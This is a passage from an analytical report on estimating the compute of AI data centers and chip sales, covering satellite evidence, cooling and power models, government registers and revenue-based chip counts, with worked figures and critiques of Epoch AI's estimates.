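The entry for March 2027 also seems to contain a mistake. Compute rises from 214,000 to 300,000 H100e, but IT power stays at 284 MW and the cost at $10.8 billion. The first five buildings average about 57 MW each, so seven should need roughly 400 MW. The compute figure was apparently updated for the two added buildings, but the power figure was not. Dividing compute by power therefore shows a sudden improvement in efficiency that is probably not real.

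Satellite images can also be used to check company announcements. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was still nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

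Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026. The original plan of 15 months was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the guide. A database that copied the first announcement would have recorded 100 MW as operating more than a year too early.

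### Deciding that a building is running

The outside of a building hardly changes on the day its servers start, so analysts look for indirect signs. For example, Epoch AI judged Building 1 at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia operational on 11 June 2025 because the structure was complete and some of its cooling-tower fans had colored streaks in a satellite image (*Huawei Horinger*). A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored streaks.

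In March 2026, water vapor seemed to be visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4, on the same campus, had cooling towers by then but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Vapor depends on the weather, so its absence from Building 4 would prove little without the comparison to Building 1. Epoch AI waited until 12 May to count Building 4, when the structure was complete, some fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Counting it raised the campus total from 19,000 to 41,000 H100e.

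Epoch AI's *Records* gives a similarly cautious estimate for Abilene, with two operational buildings and 206 MW of IT power on 24 March 2026. Two more buildings looked complete on that date, and according to a regulatory filing, one of them, Building 4, was due by then. But fewer cars stood beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside Buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that Buildings 3 and 4 were still ramping up. Counting them would have doubled the figure if they were the same size as the first two.

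The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than activity at a finished site, and thinks parked vehicles show little more than that staff are present. Epoch AI uses cars as one clue among several, which is more defensible than relying on them alone. Still, spinning fans show only that a building is getting rid of heat, not whether its racks are full or half empty.

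When no recent image covers a building, Epoch AI uses typical delays to estimate dates. A local government announced that Huawei had completed an acceptance filing for Building 2 around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished and added three months for installing servers, which gave an estimate of 22 December.

Heat is more direct evidence that a site is running, and Epoch AI sometimes checks for it with thermal images from drones. SynMax, a company that sells such flights, reports that a drone found a 52 MW unit in Red Oak, Texas, operating on 21 January 2026. An industry database still listed the unit as under construction, with a start date of 28 February. The example comes from SynMax's own advertising, but it illustrates how published dates can also be too late. Satellites may eventually provide the same evidence. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite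 launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels of up to 3.5 meters, fine enough to distinguish individual buildings.

### What the database includes

The database started with 13 large sites, all in the United States. The directory in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* had 75 sites on 4 August 2026, and a list of publications, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, gives 86 for 16 September. Epoch AI's pages do not always agree. One copy of its overview has 96 sites and 15.1 GW of IT power, while the newest has 99 sites and 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026.

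The number of sites reflects Epoch AI's research as much as construction, because many sites already existed when the analysts added them. The total power also reflects both. IT power grew by about 600 MW between those two copies of the overview, and at least 500 MW of that was new capacity at Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus, which were already in the database.

Epoch AI chooses sites by these rules:

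- It gives priority to the sites with the most computing capacity, but accepts smaller ones outside the United States to make the coverage more balanced.
- It includes only data centers that open in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, in order to concentrate on buildings designed for AI.
- It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion. In practice this limits most projections to the next two or three years.
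- It treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as near enough to count as one data center, even if they are not networked together.

Most of the sites are still in the United States, so the country's share of the database is a poor guide to its share of the world's compute. The start date also leaves out most older cloud data centers, which may hold many AI chips from before 2024 or have received new ones since.

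Each site has a main record, a series of dated entries and, where possible, records of its chips. When the database had 96 sites, it had 576 dated entries, an average of six per site. Epoch AI named a chip owner for 86 of the sites and a user for 71, and rates each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". For example, it rates Anthropic as a "speculative" user of the Canton site. The chip records also distinguish a "Company disclosure" from an "Estimate", which is important because satellite images cannot show chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who helped create the cluster list, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The database addresses this limitation only by supplementing the images with documents and assumptions.

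In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. A year later, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had over 1 GW of IT power alone, and Abilene had 824 MW, or about 1.15 GW of facility power at the ratio in its own record. The other two were apparently late. Prometheus, due in May, had 676 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia (now listed as Fairwater Atlanta), due in March, had 636 MW. Even if cooling and losses added 40%, both would be below 1 GW. Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site borderline, and it may since have lowered its size estimates for both sites. Either way, a projected date in the database can easily be off by half a year.

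### Official registers

Governments could collect much of this information directly. The European Union has done so since 2024, under rules that supplement its Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report figures such as energy use, water use and floor area each year. They must also report general measures of server capacity, but not how many AI chips of each model they have. Only totals for each country and for the Union are public, so outsiders can't use the data to confirm what is in a particular building.

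The United States has no comparable register yet. Its Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024 but stopped after two companies sued. In March 2026, it began voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, for which it identified 196 companies. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers* mentions questions about backup power and its fuels. According to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*, the questionnaire also covers electricity consumption, cooling systems and "server metrics". Those metrics could include information about AI chips, but the term is too broad to tell.

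On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports a 1 MW threshold, 1,400 respondents and a public comment period ending on 26 January 2027. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says the survey would start in 2027 and cover energy use and operating characteristics, but mentions no question about chips.

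The low threshold would still be valuable because the survey would cover sites far smaller than those Epoch AI looks for. At Canton, 1 MW of IT power supports about 750 H100e. But most data centers of that size hold ordinary servers, and an electricity figure alone would not identify the ones with AI chips.

Other American measures have higher thresholds. 商傳媒 reports that federal energy regulators have approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers using 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. It applies in the area of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Congress also passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form 861. A register that starts at 50 MW would mostly help confirm the power of sites that Epoch AI already follows, and would add little about the small sites it misses.

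## From a building's cooling and power to its chips

At most sites the number of chips is the last result in a series of calculations. Analysts estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, convert that into the power available to the servers, divide by the power each chip needs, and multiply by each chip's performance:

cooling units → cooling capacity → IT power → number of chips → H100e

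Epoch AI uses one model for the steps up to IT power and another for the rest. If a company discloses its IT power or its chips, analysts can skip the earlier steps.

### From fans to IT power

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to remove at least as much heat as the servers can produce at their peak. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict a unit's cooling capacity from features that are visible from above: the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The formulas are:

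IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity normally lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE. A hypothetical site with 110 MW of cooling capacity and an overhead of 1.1 would have 100 MW of IT power.

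The default peak PUE of 1.4 for companies other than hyperscalers is roughly the average of two published figures, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of data center power. The Uptime Institute reports 1.44 for data centers over 30 MW, and SemiAnalysis gives 1.35 for AI sites with NVIDIA chips. The Uptime figure is an ordinary PUE, so the peak value for the same buildings should be slightly higher. Researchers at NC State provide some outside support for the hyperscalers' default of 1.2, which they also used to model a 1 GW liquid-cooled site.

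Real sites will vary around both defaults. Cooling accounts for 60–80% of non-IT electricity, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, and Epoch AI notes that the efficiency of air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ by a factor of two. A company that replaces the fans inside its servers with liquid cooling may also report a higher PUE even though it uses less electricity in total, because IT power usually includes those fans.

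### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. According to the caption, the model turns this into 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, which almost exactly matches a permit that allows the towers to circulate 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute to one cooling-tower ton, and 4,396 watts to the ton:

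144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

But the permit's figure covers twice as many towers. Google filed its plans for the site under the name Westwood Solutions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google to build another data center in Omaha, Nebraska*. The state environmental regulator's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (NDEE, 2025) lists 14 towers for that company, in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons per minute, so the 144,480 gallons per minute is the total for all 28 cells. Seven towers would circulate half as much, equivalent to about 106 MW.

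The model's 210.5 MW most likely also covers 14 towers, at about 15 MW each, with the caption describing only half of them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building and 158 MW for the first two, which fits 105 MW of cooling per building much better than 210 MW. If the figure does cover 14 towers, the model is accurate to within 1%. If it covers only seven, the model was too high by a factor of two, and the match with the permit is a coincidence.

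The permit is also indirect evidence, because it gives a flow of water rather than an amount of heat. The standard conversion assumes the water cools by about 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If Google designed the towers for a drop of 14 °F, the same flow would remove 40% more heat.

The 105 MW of cooling is 1.33 times the 79 MW of IT power, which is higher than a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2. A spare tower would explain this, since the other six provide 90 MW, or 1.14 times the IT power. The backup generators provide another rough check. NDEE lists 41 main generators for Building 1, which at full load burn fuel with a heat content of about 296 MW. At 40% efficiency, which is typical for large diesel generators, they could supply about 119 MW of electricity. The building needs about 95 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the generators could run all of it. *Omaha*, a page by Cleanview, a company that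 tracks data center projects, lists Building 1's capacity as 87 MW but doesn't specify whether this is IT or facility power.

The same arithmetic also applies to planned construction. In July 2026 the state proposed to let Google build 24 more two-cell towers, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. At 15 MW each, they would add 360 MW of cooling, or about 270 MW of IT power at the ratio for the first two buildings. Epoch AI projects 158 MW for Buildings 4 and 5 together. That projection may be too low, unless the new towers are smaller or some of them serve other buildings.

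### From IT power to chips

If analysts know the chips, they can calculate the IT power from them. Epoch AI considers this more trustworthy than the cooling model, but the information is harder to obtain:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

If they know only the IT power, they turn the formula around:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

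Chip power is the thermal design power of one chip. The server overhead adds the rest of the server, such as CPUs, memory and networking. Epoch AI puts it at 1.53 for the GB200 NVL72. The IT overhead adds equipment outside the servers, such as network switches and management computers. Epoch AI sets it to 1.14 for all chips, a value it takes from NVIDIA's reference design for GB200 systems and from experts.

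The two overheads multiply to 1.74, so one watt of chip power requires 1.74 watts of IT power and 2.09 or 2.44 watts of facility power, depending on the peak PUE. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for NVIDIA chips from data sheets. It uses the combined 1.74 for chips from Google, Amazon and other companies, although their servers may have a higher or lower overhead than an NVIDIA rack.

Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power, and an analyst has to decide whether it contains GB200-type chips or H100s.

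| Step | GB200-type | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 1,200 W | 700 W |
| × server overhead | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| × IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| = IT power per chip | 2,093 W | 1,452 W |
| Chips in 100 MW | 47,800 | 68,900 |
| × H100e per chip | 2.53 | 1 |
| = H100e in 100 MW | 121,000 | 68,900 |

With GB200-type chips, the building has 31% fewer chips but 1.75 times as much compute. Even with a perfect power measurement, guessing the wrong chip generation would cause a larger error than most mistakes in the cooling model.

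The H100's factor of 1.82 comes from the older cluster database, where it covers all the IT equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Using it alone would give an estimate of 78,500 H100s in the building. The newer records seem to use both factors. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 17.3 MW for an xAI cluster in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s. With both factors, each H100 needs 1,452 watts, so the H100s need 16.0 MW in total. That leaves about 920 watts for each A100, which is plausible for a 400-watt chip with its overheads.

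Published figures for rack power can also be incomplete. Tetra Tech's *Taking the Heat Out of AI* (2024), a guide from an engineering consultancy, gives the power of a GB200 NVL72 as 97.2 kW. That is exactly the sum of 72 GPUs at 1,200 watts and 36 CPUs at 300 watts, so the figure probably leaves out everything else in the rack. Epoch AI's overhead implies about 132 kW per rack. An analyst who used 97.2 kW, or 1,350 watts per GPU, with the IT overhead would estimate that the building holds 65,000 GPUs, for a total of 164,000 H100e, which is more than a third too high.

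### Inferring the chips from the owner and the date

Owners rarely disclose which chips are in a building. When they don't, Epoch AI uses its *AI Chip Owners* database, launched in April 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The database covers the largest US hyperscalers and cloud companies, xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the institute divides its estimates of total chip sales among owners, using statements from sellers such as NVIDIA, analysts' estimates and media reports of large purchases. It assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. The database tracks who owns the chips rather than who uses them, which is enough for this purpose.

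One view of the database shows how many chips of each type an owner acquired in each quarter. Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the types of chip its owner was receiving one quarter before it opened, which allows time for installation. For a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes NVIDIA's B200. Part of the ownership data comes from Epoch AI's own study of xAI and Amazon sites, so for this step Epoch AI uses only the data that is independent of that study.

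The record for Omaha shows how much depends on the date. Epoch AI gives all five buildings the same IT power:

| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power (MW) | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
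| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The last building gets ten times the compute of the first for the same electricity. Building 5 also gets 32% more than Building 4 because it should open six months later. A construction delay therefore raises a building's projected eventual compute. That may be realistic, since Google would have newer chips to install by then, but the 2028 figures are forecasts of chip design as much as of construction.

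Google has two other sites with 237 MW of IT power each, the same as Omaha's first three buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* lists 101,000 H100e for a site a few miles away, compared with 199,000 for Omaha, and assumes that the site uses the older TPU v4, v5e and v5p. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* lists 339,000 for a site across the river in Iowa, where the assumed chips include TPU v6e and v7. Compute at these two sites differs by a factor of 3.4 despite their identical power.

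This method assumes that a building contains the mix of chips its owner typically buys, but real buildings may differ. A company can move older chips into a new building or replace the chips in an old one, and a satellite image would not show the replacement. The method is most reliable when a company buys mostly one type of chip at a time, and least reliable when it buys several types with very different efficiencies.

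The correction can be large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the institute cut its compute estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while its estimate of the site's IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed the site held 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It replaced most of these with a larger number of other chips, including 83,600 of NVIDIA's H20, 33,300 of the older Ascend 910B and 33,100 of the newer Ascend 950PR.

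Analysts may also be wrong about whether a building has AI chips at all. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an April 2026 correction to its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI had counted five of Meta's ordinary data centers there as refitted with 129,000 H100s. It had also counted a tent-like building. An industry expert familiar with the project explained that the H100s were elsewhere and that the tent was not for AI. The projected total fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

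### Abilene and New Carlisle

The two largest sites with a known outside user show the chip's effect on a bigger scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 818,000 H100e on 1,037 MW. New Carlisle has 20% less compute despite having 26% more power, because it uses mostly Amazon's Trainium2, while Abilene uses NVIDIA's B200 and B300.

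| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | Chips in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | 237 | 101,000 | 426 | TPU v4, v5e, v5p |
| xAI in Atlanta | 17.3 | 11,470 | 663 | H100, A100 |
| Amazon, Canton | 284 | 214,000 | 754 | Trainium2 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 | Trainium2 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | B200, B300 |
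| Google Council Bluffs (East) | 237 | 339,000 | 1,430 | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |

The ratios are also useful for finding assumptions that a record does not state. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle have 754 H100e per MW, the same as Canton. Buildings 17 and 18, which Epoch AI added in October 2026, have about 1,040. The ratio is almost the same for the planned Buildings 19–32, which Epoch AI expects to contain Trainium3. Epoch AI seems to have assumed Trainium3 in Buildings 17 and 18 as well, although the record's summary names only Trainium2.

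The record's estimate for the first seven buildings can be compared with public figures. Amazon Web Services' chief executive said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported nearly 500,000 in seven buildings. Amazon rates the chip at about 1.3 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit performance, or 0.66 H100e. The record's 300,000 H100e therefore correspond to about 457,000 chips, which is 9% below 500,000 and reasonably close for an estimate of this kind.

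The record for Abilene may be slightly too high. Epoch AI lists 302,400 B300s in six of the buildings, or 50,400 per building, the same number as for the B200. This works out to 2.04 kW of IT power per B300. For Meta's site in Aiken, the same set of updates lists 58,300 B300s on 129 MW, or 2.21 kW each. At 2.21 kW each, the six Abilene buildings would hold about 279,000 B300s, and the site's total would fall by about 6%.

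### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI compared the cooling model's estimates with actual cooling capacity in two cases, including Omaha, and describes the estimates as nearly perfect. In other cases, it used a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference.

The model is probably less accurate on new sites than these results suggest. Its errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted it using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions for which the operator sets it up.

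Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means a range of 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. In 2025, Epoch AI described these margins as "surprisingly narrow". They are narrow for estimates based on images of fans, but wide for comparing two sites of similar size.

Not knowing the chip type adds further uncertainty. If the same building could hold either H100s or GB200-type chips, the estimate ranges from about 49,000 to 169,000 H100e. The owner and the date usually rule out one of the two, which narrows the range.

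Abilene is the best-documented case. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's facility power, some from companies' statements and some from its own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. Crusoe, the site's developer, reported 103 MW of IT power per building, and dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43.

According to Epoch AI's record, an executive at Oracle, Crusoe's partner, told investors on 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total. This is again 103 MW per building and implies 824 MW for the whole site. Until late October, Epoch AI had projected 843 MW, almost exactly what the chip formula gives for eight buildings with 50,400 GPUs each at 2,093 watts. The formula was therefore about 2% too high. But the companies had already disclosed how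 many chips each building could hold, and that much information is available for few sites.

The formula can also settle what a company has counted. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives Abilene 400,000 GB200 boards with 800,000 Blackwell chips in total, and 1.2 GW of electrical power. Cleanview also gives about 1.2 GW as the site's planned capacity. At 2,093 watts each, 800,000 chips would need nearly 1.7 GW for the IT equipment alone. With 400,000 chips, the IT power is 837 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.4 brings the site to 1.17 GW. The developer's "GB200" must therefore mean a single GPU, and heise online's chip count is double the actual number.

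**Fairwater**, Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is the clearest failure. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers outside the building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building that size. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water, while an air-cooled condenser only blows air past hot pipes, so each of its fans removes much less heat. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, describes closed-loop dry coolers that serve over 90% of the facility.

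Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW of IT power for Building 1, about a quarter of the first result, and no longer lists the cooling model among its sources. At a peak PUE of 1.2, this is 443 MW of facility power. Lockwood used photographs to identify the site as a 450 MW project that Microsoft had announced, so the new figure looks about right. Epoch AI caught the original error because the result was absurd, but a figure only 50% too high might have gone unnoticed.

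Projections for the site have also changed a great deal. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, but called the estimate more speculative than its others. The current record has only two buildings running by then, with 737 MW of IT power, or roughly 880 MW for the facility. Part of the reduction is due to Microsoft replacing the design for the remaining land with a plan for nine buildings, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. An unresolved discrepancy is that the regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, far more than the two buildings seem to need.

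The cooling model doesn't cover **Amazon's standard buildings** because they lack visible fans. These include the buildings at New Carlisle, the largest site in the database by IT power. Epoch AI estimates the power of the existing buildings there from regulatory filings, chip efficiency and reports by others. For Buildings 19–32, it uses an air-quality permit that Amazon filed in May 2026. The records list about 57 MW of IT power for each of the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle and the five at Canton, so a mistake about the standard design would affect both sites.

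### Where SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI differ

SemiAnalysis's commercial model is one of the few outside comparisons for Epoch AI's database. It covers about 5,000 facilities and uses similar evidence, including permits, property records, power-use data, and satellite images that computer vision software checks for progress. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), an article in an industry newsletter, compared SemiAnalysis's public list of the ten largest AI data centers with Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth and put Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the first two places.

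Much of this disagreement is about what to count as one site. SemiAnalysis combines campuses if fast networks link them well enough to train a model across them, and its Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs. Epoch AI uses a 10 km rule of thumb and lists Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) separately, at 237 MW each. Counted as one site, the three would have 711 MW and rank fourth in Epoch AI's current list, ahead of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, even though the estimate for each building would stay the same.

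The other difference affects the number of chips. SemiAnalysis separates AI from ordinary cloud computing, and estimates that Google's Columbus sites have over 1 GW of capacity but only about 500 MW for AI, according to *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch AI's chip formula instead assigns all of a building's IT power to AI servers once analysts have decided that the building is for AI. If half of the load in Google's Omaha buildings were ordinary cloud servers, the cooling towers would look the same, but the site would have about 100,000 H100e instead of 199,000.

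## Counting chips from sellers' accounts

Chip companies report their revenue every quarter, so researchers can estimate how many chips they have sold without finding a single building. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *Data on AI Chip Sales*, describe how Epoch AI does this for its database of estimated shipments. The database has since added a sixth designer, the Chinese company Cambricon. If a seller discloses enough, the calculation has two steps:

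units of a chip = AI revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

H100e = units × H100e per chip

### NVIDIA's revenue, divided by its prices

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its NVIDIA estimates. NVIDIA reports its data center revenue each quarter and divides it into "Compute" and "Networking". Epoch AI uses only the Compute revenue, and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud rental. NVIDIA doesn't consistently break down sales by chip, but its executives have given many of the percentages in comments to investors.

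For example, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, NVIDIA's compute revenue was $102.3 billion, of which about $99.2 billion was hardware if the hardware share was 97%. NVIDIA said Blackwell chips earned $11 billion in the last quarter. The H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, brought in about 13% of revenue, or $12.9 billion. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200, NVIDIA's Hopper-generation chips. The prices below are the midpoints (geometric means) of Epoch AI's ranges.

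| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Midpoint | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | | 4.03 million | | 3.58 million |

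Epoch AI's table also lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 963,000 H20s for calendar 2024, which shares eleven months with that fiscal year. It lists only 201,000 Blackwell chips because calendar 2024 excludes January 2025.

Prices are the weakest input. At $25,000 each, the same revenue would mean 3.0 million H100s and H200s sold, and at $32,000 only 2.35 million. The prices come from press reports and analysts, who often don't specify whether they mean a bare GPU or a share of a complete server. NVIDIA's revenue has the same ambiguity, since the company sells some of its GPUs inside servers. By one estimate, a complete eight-GPU server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone. But according to a 2023 article, NVIDIA's own servers brought in only 20% of its data center revenue, so server parts other than GPUs probably made up less than a tenth of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price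 ranges to allow for the ambiguity.

For Blackwell, Epoch AI starts with the price of a 72-GPU rack, which the bank HSBC estimates at $2.6 million and SemiAnalysis at up to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Epoch AI adjusts for the part of that money that counts as networking revenue and for components supplied by other companies, and arrives at $35,000 to $40,000. It then extends the range to $33,000–42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

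### The check against NVIDIA's own count

In late 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, not counting sales to China.

Small print on Huang's slide shows that his figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counts each GPU's two dies (pieces of silicon) separately, so it represents 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. An analyst who multiplied 6 million by 2.53 would get 15.2 million H100e instead of 7.6 million, an error equal to almost half of the world total at the time.

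| Through October 2025, excluding China | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in GPUs | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The errors nearly cancel in the number of GPUs. They cancel less in H100e, because each missing Blackwell GPU counts for 2.53.

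Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, but the revenue figures match less closely. Epoch AI's model attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, compared with Huang's $100 billion. Some of the extra revenue could come from server parts, software or the L40, a lesser data center GPU that the model doesn't include. The L40 can't account for much, since one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of sales in 2023.

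Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell difference. The model's 2.54 million GPUs have 5.1 million dies, and Epoch AI thinks a chief executive would be more likely to round down than up. It suggests three other explanations:

- The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The 0.3 million extra Hopper GPUs are worth about $8.5 billion, enough for roughly 0.2 million Blackwell GPUs, so this would close a little under half of the gap.
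- NVIDIA may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes. In that case the GPU count would rise, but the average compute per GPU would fall.
- The price estimates may simply be too high. The model's average is about $39,000 per Blackwell GPU. For the same revenue to cover 3 million, the average would have to be $33,000, the very bottom of the range for the cheaper of the two main systems.

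A combination is more plausible than any one of these. If the $8.5 billion also moved to Blackwell, prices would need to be only 8% lower. NVIDIA also said that by April 2025 large cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-GPU racks per week, which suggests that the model's count is too low. At that rate they would install about 936,000 GPUs in a quarter, while the model estimates that NVIDIA shipped 651,000 Blackwell GPUs in the second quarter of 2025 and 888,000 in the third.

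The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's statement to set its prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had started. The Blackwell comparison is closer to a real test, and the model's estimate was off by more than its stated uncertainty. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for all the Blackwell batches in Epoch AI's table add up to only 2.97 million.

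### AMD and Google

AMD reports its data center revenue without separating AI chips from ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates the AI share for each quarter using the company's comments and its statement that Instinct AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates AI chip revenue of $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about chip prices.

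Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it receives, but it buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI revenue for 2025. Broadcom's executives said custom AI chips made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and networking products the rest. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the chip revenue to Google, partly because Google's total capital spending grew at a similar rate.

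There is no public price for a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the production cost. It adds up the estimated costs of the silicon, memory, packaging, circuit board and testing, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The TPU v7 costs its seller an estimated $4,600 to $5,500. At a cost of $5,000 and a 60% margin, Google would pay $12,500, close to the median estimate of $12,000. But the margin could be anywhere from 50% to 65%, and the price is 43% higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. Among outside estimates, one research firm gave $8,000, *The Information* reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. The same spending would buy 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

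The mix of TPU models matters even more:

| TPU | Median price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

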